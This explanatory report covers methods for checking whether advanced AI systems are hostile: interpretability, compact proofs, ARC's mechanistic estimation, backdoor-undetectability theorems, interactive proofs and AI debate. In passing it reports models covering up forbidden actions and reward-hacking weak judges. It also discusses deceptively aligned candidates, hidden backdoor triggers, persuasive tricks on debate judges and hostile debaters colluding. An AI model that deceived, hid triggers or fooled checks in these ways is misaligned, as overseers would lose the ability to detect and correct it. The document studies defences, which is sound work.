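Nanda replied to this kind of optimism a few days after Amodei's essay appeared. He had once seen interpretability as the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thought that people who held this view were right about the flaws of behavioural tests but ignored equally serious flaws in interpretability, including errors in the tools and the lack of known correct answers to check their results against. He doubted that any current line of research would make either approach highly reliable for superintelligence. By "highly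 reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is close to the 1-in-1,000 target.

He was less sure what would happen if many advanced AI systems worked on the problem, and he still wanted people to do interpretability research. He thought it added evidence whose errors are partly independent of those in other tests, and made it riskier for a system to attempt deception.

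The largest research teams have since moved closer to Nanda's position. By December 2025, his own team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a similar change. His team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of misbehaviour.

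Lindsey says that the need for practical tools has become more urgent, not that full understanding is impossible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning reveals less. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking". This makes interpretability more valuable for catching misbehaviour. But proving that a network contains no hostile plan would require something much closer to the complete account that both teams no longer treat as their main goal.

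The figures are less discouraging if interpretability only has to catch what behavioural tests miss. Suppose half the candidates are hostile and the tests catch 99% of those. A second check with a 10% false-alarm rate could then miss up to 9% of the remaining hostile candidates and still meet the 1-in-1,000 target. With a miss rate of 42%, the risk would be about 1 in 215. But the remaining hostile candidates would have passed every behavioural test, and a tool that works on flattery and chocolate recipes may do much worse on them.

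## Can the chance of a catastrophic output be calculated from the weights?

Nobody can yet calculate from a large language model's weights how often it would produce a catastrophic output. Researchers can do similar calculations for tiny trained networks, and for larger untrained networks with random weights. Such a calculation would be valuable because it could work even if a hostile candidate behaved well in tests and nobody understood the network. However, under common cryptographic assumptions, some networks could have behaviour that no feasible inspection of the finished weights would reveal, so the calculation may also need a record of the training process.

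### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but this takes too long for all but the smallest networks. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to get a guarantee with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each of which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could try them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

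The weights show that each network uses a simple method. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, so a 5 gets about 40 times as much as a 2. It then copies whatever it attends to.

This explanation shortens the proof as follows:

1. Attention takes a weighted average, so the network's behaviour on a varied list follows from its behaviour on simpler ones. Take the list 3, 9, 5, 2. If the network is right on every list that has 9 as its largest number, 2 as its last, and copies of at most one of the numbers 3 and 5, it is also right on the original list.
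2. The order of the first three numbers barely matters, so the proof checks only the worst order in each case.
3. The proof counts a list as correct only if all its simpler versions pass. The share of such lists is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by treating many small numbers as a single case and replacing tables of weights with simpler approximations, but each step weakened the guarantee.

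| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof is sound even if the explanation is wrong, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation only weakens the guarantee.

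But even the best of the short proofs allows for nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks actually make. That may be acceptable for a claim about average accuracy, but an input that causes a rare catastrophic output could easily be among the 4.7% of inputs the proof does not cover.

### What stopped compact proofs from scaling

Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of small errors as the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each able to shift the output by 0.1 in either direction. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is usually around 10. A proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 1,000. In one case, they approximated four tables of weights separately, and the worst-case error of the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.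 They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

Explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports on 100 small networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. A proof based on an explanation of how the networks work guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of them, but could guarantee only 0% for the rest. Many of the rest turned out not to work the way the explanation described. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) concerns networks that do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had explained most parts of these networks, but for the ReLU layers they could only list the result for every input, which saves no work over testing every input.

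People also had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to describe many layers. A general procedure can turn that description into a proof. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for individual layers, but the error for the whole model was too large to guarantee anything.

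### Estimating without proving

Gross and colleagues, whose work ARC funded, suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. This is now ARC's main approach. Researchers deduce a mechanistic estimate from the weights and make reasonable assumptions about whatever they can't explain, such as that unrelated errors mostly cancel. The estimate can be wrong, but the mere possibility of a worst case doesn't make it useless.

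ARC illustrates the benefit with a catastrophe detector that raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each holds for one output in a million, and that the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The chance of an alarm is then

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

A developer who ran the model and waited for an alarm would need about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each, or about three million in total.

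The saving requires the three conditions to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The difficult part is therefore showing from the weights that they are independent.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2^n, counting the 100 observed outputs as 1 and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest unless the weights gave a reason to expect 1 there too. A hostile candidate could not improve such an estimate much by behaving well in tests.

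Winer applies the same rule to the network's parts. If two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic method can't assume they usually are. He describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Examining neurons one at a time would not achieve this, because deception would come from how the neurons work together.

ARC expects the explanations to be written in a formal language and read by another program, so people don't need to understand them. They may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible.

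### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation. Suppose a circuit turns 100 bits into a 0 or a 1, and it outputs 1 for 49% of inputs instead of the 50% we would estimate from a simple argument. About 10,000 random samples would be enough to detect the difference. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance across 2^100 inputs, so ARC argues that there must be a reason for it. Perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. A method that used this fact could get the exact answer by trying all 1,024.

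To state the principle precisely, let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. Here x is the random part of the input and c is a context, which sets the question being asked. G is the estimator and π is the explanation it receives. The number ε sets the precision, and 1/ε² is the number of samples that G has to match. The principle says that every type of network has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, such that for every ε:

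- G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- avg_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − avg_x M_θ(c, x))²] ≤ ε² × avg_c[var_x M_θ(c, x)].
- G is mechanistic.

In the second condition, "avg" means average and "var" means variance. The left side is G's average squared error, and the right side is the error of ordinary sampling with 1/ε² samples. The context c is included because π could otherwise just contain the answer. A short explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts.

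This version says only that an explanation exists, which is little help if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a second program that works alongside training. The training program T turns a string of random bits s into weights T(s). The explaining program E uses the same bits to produce an explanation E(s), and takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. The second condition becomes

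avg_c,s[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − avg_x M_T(s)(c, x))²] ≤ ε² × avg_c,s[var_x M_T(s)(c, x)].

If explaining took as long as training, a safe system would cost about twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. But this condition applies to the average over all the networks that training might produce, so a method could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a rare network, such as the one hostile candidate in an otherwise safe pool.

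Matching sampling would also not be enough for very rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion and G has to match a million samples. The principle then allows a typical error of about 3 in 100 million, so an estimate of zero would pass. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

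There is also no proof that surprising behaviour always has a short explanation. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state a version of this idea for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. It says that every network with a certain unusual property has a short explanation that a fast program can check, while 99% of random networks have no such explanation. They take no position on whether it is true.

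### Cumulant propagation

ARC's best results so far come from a method called cumulant propagation, which calculates how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One unit computes 0.6x1 + 0.8x2, which also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Its ReLU averages about 0.40. A second unit computes 0.8x1 − 0.6x2, and its ReLU also averages about 0.40. If the output is three times the first ReLU minus the second, we can calculate its average as 3 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.80 without running the network on any input.

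A second layer would be harder, because a ReLU's output doesn't follow a bell curve, and outputs from the same layer can depend on each other. The method keeps track of these effects with cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants measure how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. The method has four steps:

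1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. Use the layer's weights to calculate the cumulants of the sums entering its units.
3. Approximate the effect of the ReLUs on those cumulants.
4. Repeat for each layer. The first-order cumulant at the end is the estimated average output.

Including higher-order cumulants makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and 16.8 million third-order ones, counting repeats.

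In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested this on multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks without attention. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such networks when their weights are random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the basic algorithm dates from 2022 but needed several new details to be accurate. For instance, it must treat a unit's relationship with itself, which is much stronger, more carefully than its relationships with other units. Without these details, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

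For networks with four hidden layers, each 256 units wide, the best versions were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, and over 100 times in some cases. They did better than sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of about 10 million. To check the estimates, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With two hidden layers, the efficiency gain was about 1,000-fold, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

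Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the advantage grows in proportion to the width once the network is wide enough and the required precision is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, but the experiments with ReLU followed the predicted pattern. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its time on other steps, so the gain in running time is smaller.

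The method also worked for fairly rare events. Wu and colleagues made the network's last step output whether a value exceeded 3, and gave the method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples would take. For events with a chance of around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%. That many samples would almost always have included no such event. The method beat every alternative they tried until the chance fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

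This is an advance over sampling and the kind of calculation a developer would need. But these networks had learned nothing, so they could not contain a plan or a hidden trigger.

### What is missing

Trained networks are the largest gap. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the cumulants it ignores are usually small. Training can make those cumulants large, and a method that tracks only small groups of units might miss a trigger that depends on many units acting together. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that existing methods can handle. Nobody knows how to do this in general. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

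ARC has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Such a network computes a function close to a complicated polynomial. The explanation lists the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes a program could collect during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum only when the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and was still looking for an efficient method for other cases.

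Wu and colleagues' results also don't cover transformers. Very deep networks are an open problem even with random weights. ARC expects networks that reuse the same weights in a loop to be much harder, because they can carry out any computation and so can contain more complicated structure. A language model also reuses the same weights in a loop when it writes text.

The input distribution is another problem, because the questions people will ask an AI system are harder to describe than a bell curve. Winer accepts that developers would have to learn about these questions from samples. He argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the world's data to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, as training has shaped the model. Developers could sample the inputs and use mechanistic methods only on the model. He says ARC has spent very little time on the details.

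ARC also needs a mathematical definition of the outcome it wants to avoid, and its catastrophe detector is only a substitute for one. Winer considers this problem the most neglected part of the research.

To speed up the work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, calls the research "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

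### Doubts about estimating rare catastrophes

Even with a good method for trained networks, a developer would have to choose which inputs to calculate over. Hilton suggests a deliberately vague distribution. In his example, a model waits until 2032 to misbehave, and testers would struggle to write newspaper articles from 2032 that pass as real. They could instead describe a distribution of articles in which the president's name and other details are random. Almost every article would look fake, but a few might be convincing. The estimator would not need to find one of these, because it might be able to detect from the weights that three neurons each respond to one detail and that the model misbehaves when all three are active. The estimated chance of misbehavior would be tiny, but developers would learn from it that the trigger existed.

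Critics doubt that this would work for a trigger that nobody can guess, such as the solution to a puzzle that people will not solve for decades. Random text would contain the solution so rarely that even a perfectly accurate estimate would be practically zero. Hilton answers that developers might be able to describe a distribution indirectly, for example as "all correct solutions to this puzzle", even if they cannot produce a solution. But they would still have to think of the right puzzle, or find it in the weights.

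Another criticism is that the properties of real inputs are correlated. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary. Multiplying the three probabilities would give the wrong answer if untrue messages tended to be unkind. The weights may not contain the information needed to correct this error, because the correlation depends on how people write rather than on the model.

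Some probabilities may also be too complicated to calculate at all, such as the chance that a chatbot given ten random dictionary words would write a reply ending in a death threat. A story could lead to that ending in countless ways, and if the chatbot could search the web, the chance would also depend on what it found. This is a strong objection to precise estimates of ordinary misbehaviour, but a weaker one to selection, where the developer mainly needs to distinguish a system that would sometimes decide to cause a catastrophe from one that never would.

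*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that nobody knows how a program with a limited computing budget can decide well which parts of a network are worth explaining. According to a later reply, ARC's newer plan avoids this problem by using a family of estimators with different computing budgets. Neither side can yet point to an example in a large trained network.

### Behaviour that no efficient inspection can find

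A more fundamental objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers think indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that programs can be rewritten so that two with the same behaviour can't be told apart in any feasible amount of time. Winer acknowledges that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

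Several theorems about backdoors make this objection precise. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone with a secret key control or exploit a network's behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. First, a dishonest trainer can alter any classifier so that people who can only run it can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. Second, for certain simple networks, even people who have all the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell an altered network from a normal one.

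A check might still catch the trigger at the moment it appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker changes a program's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. A defender then receives either the original program with an ordinary input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to tell which. With unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win if the two programs differ on few enough inputs, but with realistic computing power, the defender can do little better than guess at random against the hardest programs.

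The same researchers found an efficient defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The defender only has to check whether an input led to an unusually long series of questions. The difficulty of defence therefore depends on the kind of program, and it is unclear whether trained networks are more like decision trees or more like obfuscated programs.

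| Result | What is infeasible | Where it applies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, without access to the weights | Finding an input on which the altered and original networks differ | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, with full access | Telling altered networks from normal ones | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are hard |
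| Christiano and colleagues | Recognising the trigger when it appears | General programs, in the worst case | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

A fourth result sounds stronger but is less relevant here. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that some backdoors in deep networks are almost undetectable even with unlimited computing power. The result covers networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that don't greatly magnify or shrink differences between their inputs, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs with unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can feasibly find such pairs.

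This can't hide a hostile network among safe ones. The altered and normal networks have almost the same distribution of weights, and networks with the same weights behave the same way, so if hardly any normal networks were hostile, hardly any altered ones could be. Normal networks of this kind contain such pairs too, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing where one is. The earlier theorems are more worrying for selection because they allow two networks to behave differently on some input without any feasible way to detect the difference.

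A mechanistic estimate would be especially vulnerable to such hidden behaviour. A compact proof has to allow for the worst case wherever part of the network is unexplained, so it would fail to certify the network. A mechanistic estimate treats the unexplained parts as unrelated, so it could be reassuringly low. The developer could reject networks whose ordinary abilities the estimator failed to predict, because that failure would show the explanation was incomplete. But an explanation could account for everything a network did in tests and still miss a single trigger for the hidden behaviour.

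### Would ordinary training produce such a network?

These theorems involve an attacker who deliberately hides something. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers the case where the attacker is training itself. A deceptively aligned model resembles a network with a backdoor because it behaves well on ordinary inputs and badly on inputs that suggest it is no longer in training. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated programs in the theorems.

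However, even imperfect obfuscation can defeat today's methods. ARC notes that most trained networks are already largely unreadable to researchers, so it treats the theoretical possibility as a practical warning. The danger would be greater if a hostile AI had helped train the candidate.

The analogy may also make defence look easier than it is. In the game that Christiano and colleagues studied, the trigger is random, whereas a deceptive system would choose its own, probably after careful reasoning about what testers could reproduce. One winning strategy in the game is to train several new models on the suspect model's outputs and compare their answers with the suspect model's. ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, because the new models might become deceptive for the same reasons as the suspect model.

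### Watching the structure form

ARC's main reply is that a developer can see more than the finished network. The attacks in the theorems depend on a secret, and anyone who knew the secret could easily detect the change. Ordinary training has no such secret. The developer has the starting weights, the data and every later adjustment, and could record each new piece of structure as it appears. The explaining program E in the "train and explain" version of the principle is meant to keep this record. Winer thinks any check that has to withstand deliberate deception needs this kind of monitoring.

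He gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a string of random bits are enough to recreate the whole network, so in that sense they are a short and complete explanation of its structure, even though the weights are unreadable. But using this explanation directly would mean training the network again, which would produce the same unreadable weights. A useful explanation has to be quicker to use, and ARC has only early ideas about what it would look like.

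Monitoring also works only if the record is complete. If a saboteur prepared a hidden program elsewhere and inserted it into the weights, the record would show the insertion but not how the program worked. A developer who started from weights that someone else had trained would face the same problem. The developer could discard any candidate that lacked a complete record.

The explaining program would also have to be trustworthy, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the explanation it receives. ARC leaves this requirement out partly because some true facts about how training selected a network have no short proof. The lack of verification is a serious disadvantage compared with compact proofs, where a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee. AI systems now write much of the code at leading companies, and if a hostile one wrote the explaining program, it could make a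 dangerous candidate look safe by leaving a single trigger out of the explanation.

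## Can a weaker checker judge a stronger system?

A weak checker can judge a much stronger system's work if the claim is exact and the stronger system has to prove it. Simple programs already check AI-generated proofs that mathematicians had not found. Verdicts that depend on human judgement are much less reliable, and for now any verdict on whether a system is hostile depends on it. Some researchers argue that no simple method could ever predict whether a highly intelligent system is safe.

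### The self-prediction argument

In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that aligning an AI first requires predicting whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They suspect that this can't be done, for the following reason:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will turn out, because it has to weigh the reasons before it knows the result.
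2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe must be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method that is much simpler than itself.
4. The system could therefore use the predictor to learn what it would decide about harming people before it had deliberated.
5. This contradicts step 1, so the predictor can't exist.

If the argument worked, it would rule out a predictor even for one particular system, whereas the halting problem only rules out a single method that works for every program.

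Step 1 is plausible for the details of a decision, but not for everything about it. A beginner who plays a strong chess engine can be almost certain of losing without foreseeing a single move. It is also possible to prove that the engine's next move will be legal without searching for the best one. Similarly, a safety predictor would need to know only whether the system will harm people. If no reason the system could ever encounter would lead it to do so, predicting that it won't harm anyone doesn't require weighing those reasons. If the question remains open until the system has thought about it, the developer can reject that system.

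Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar example, the Go program AlphaGo. They accept that we don't need to know its next move if we know that it is trying to win, but reply that we don't know what a trained network is trying to do. They describe a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. When it is given red paint, it paints the floor, because it had learned to seek red. Their reply is good because we trust the chess engine to win after seeing it win so many games, whereas a hostile candidate's good record is weak evidence of its aims. But this makes predicting a candidate's aims difficult rather than impossible.

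Step 2 is doubtful, because the verifier α,β-CROWN uses far more computation than the small networks it analyses but is not intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a predictor more complex than the AI might also be intelligent, and so need its own predictor. They regard a "stupid but complex" predictor as purely hypothetical, but such tools already exist for small networks and exact specifications. Step 3 can also fail, because a developer can check a frozen network before running it and prevent the network from accessing the check.

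They concede that the argument doesn't apply to predictions that are only probable. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. A developer also needs only a low enough error rate, not certainty. They respond that the error margin would need a proof too, and they cite a 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If so, a controller might be as complex and dangerous as the AI. But a check that gives one verdict before the system runs doesn't have to regulate it.

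### Processes without a shortcut

The idea that deliberation can't be cut short resembles computational irreducibility. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced this term in the 1980s for processes whose outcome we can find only by running them step by step. One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a single black cell in an endless row of white ones. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true, and white otherwise:

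- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black.

The cells in the middle soon look random, and Wolfram suspected there is no quick way to find the colour of the central cell after a billion steps.

Other facts about Rule 30 are easy to prove without running it. The black cells can spread only one place in each direction per step, so a cell 1,000 places from the starting cell can't turn black before step 1,000.

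A superintelligence's reasoning may well be irreducible, in which case no check could predict all of it, but a check might still prove a limit on where it could lead. Nobody knows whether hostility in a trained network is predictable, like the spread of the pattern, or unpredictable, like the colour of its central cell.

### Checking an answer without finding it

A mathematical proof, like a completed sudoku, can be much easier to check than to find. Proof checkers such as Coq, which confirmed the busy beaver result, rely on this. In a formal language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker compares each step with the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. It doesn't need to represent why the proof works or how anyone found it, so its core can be small enough for people to inspect. Even a more capable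 prover can't make the checker accept an invalid proof unless the core has a bug.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that a formal version of the argument passed proof checkers. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Proof checkers are good at catching such errors.

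A developer could use the same method to select a candidate. A powerful AI, even one that might be hostile, could write a proof that the candidate meets a specification, and a simple program could check the proof. However, nobody can yet define "not hostile" exactly enough to prove it. Even for an exact specification, the shortest proof that the candidate meets it on every input may be far too long to write down.

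### Questioning an untrusted prover

Interactive proofs can overcome the lack of a short proof. The checker, called the verifier, asks the prover questions that depend on random choices.

Suppose a system has two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and it misbehaves only when both are 1. The formula xy then equals 1 for the bad input and 0 for the other three, so adding up xy over all four inputs gives the number of bad inputs, which is 1. A dishonest prover claims that the number is 0:

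1. The verifier asks for the sum over the two values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x × 0 + x × 1 = x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as 1 − 2x.
2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 1 to a million, say 7, and uses it in place of x. The false formula gives −13, but the true sum is 7 × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7, so the verifier rejects the claim.

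The system would never receive 7 as an input, but the formula still has a value there. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line can match the true one at no more than one of the million numbers.

With 100 inputs, the verifier couldn't calculate the sum in step 2, so it would make the prover justify that sum in the same way, removing one input per round. After 100 rounds, the verifier would have to calculate only one value of the original formula, whereas trying every combination of inputs would take 2^100 calculations. More complicated formulas give curves that can cross more than once, so the verifier chooses from a larger range of numbers.

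In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with limited computing power can check any claim in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes determining whether any input makes a network produce a forbidden output, if the network uses fixed-precision numbers and has a fixed input length. In principle, an ordinary computer could therefore verify with near certainty that a network has no such inputs by questioning an untrusted prover.

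The prover still has to do the hard computation. An honest prover might have to add up 2^100 values, which is probably too many even for a superintelligence unless the network has structure that allows a shortcut. The verifier also needs a formula for what counts as bad. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone could adapt such methods to human judgement, because the verifier would essentially have to "read the code" behind that judgement.

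### Debate between AIs

Debate is an attempt to get some of this power while keeping a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs argue for opposite answers and the judge reward the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. One AI defends the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller details until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. The judge can look this up without understanding the rest of the software.

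A judge may need to read very little to settle a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one AI writes down the result of every step of a calculation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. If each step combines two bits, the judge can settle a dispute over a trillion steps by reading about 43 bits: 40 to locate the step and three for its inputs and result. The paper proves that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a similarly small amount of reading, as long as the debaters have unlimited computing power.

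Real debaters might not be able to find the error. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but to point to a false claim they would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do that. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the 2025 protocol, the opponent gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one, and the first debater has to show where those probabilities are wrong. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the opponent wins. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which guarantees good results on average but not for every question.

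Li and colleagues proved a stronger result in October 2026. Their rules work for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a method, and lists 66 that do. If most of the 99 don't, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so an opponent who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. Alice then has to defend that claim in the same way, and this repeats until the dispute reaches a question that a person can answer. With five levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of exposing a lie, so about 7,000 debates would expose it 99.9% of the time, while checking every claim would take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

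If Alice listed only 50 of the 99 papers, one false claim would overturn her conclusion, and her opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore make her lose. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do much better as long as the debate can use only people's judgements and not information about how they make them.

This is a serious problem for selection. "The candidate never misbehaves" is true only if the candidate behaves well on every input, so a single input that triggers misbehavior makes it false. An honest debater who defended a safe candidate by arguing input by input would lose. The debater would need an argument that could hold up despite a few mistakes, perhaps one about how the network works. Nobody knows whether such arguments exist for large networks.

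Debate also relies on each AI wanting to win. Two hostile systems might both prefer that a hostile candidate pass.

### How well the judges do

The theorems mostly assume that the human answers at the end of a debate are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for conversations between a person and one AI. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers would have to measure both.

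Debate helps people judge claims more accurately, but not enough to make them reliable. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from only one AI didn't help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%. Guessing would give 50%, though the questions were designed so that about half the participants started with a wrong belief. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse.

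Rhetoric can also change verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. When one side used tricks such as needless jargon, fallacies or extra length, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study used only debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. A superintelligence trained to win might find much more effective tricks.

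Adding a critic helps AI judges only under some conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems. A critic helped in three of five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them.

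Debate may be more useful in training than in a final check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The judge favoured long text, and in early runs the critic won almost every debate by writing more and more, so the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Such training would help selection if it raised the base rate of safe candidates.

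### Trusting a successor

A superintelligence that designed its own successor might have to judge a system stronger than itself. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to this that comes from Löb's theorem.

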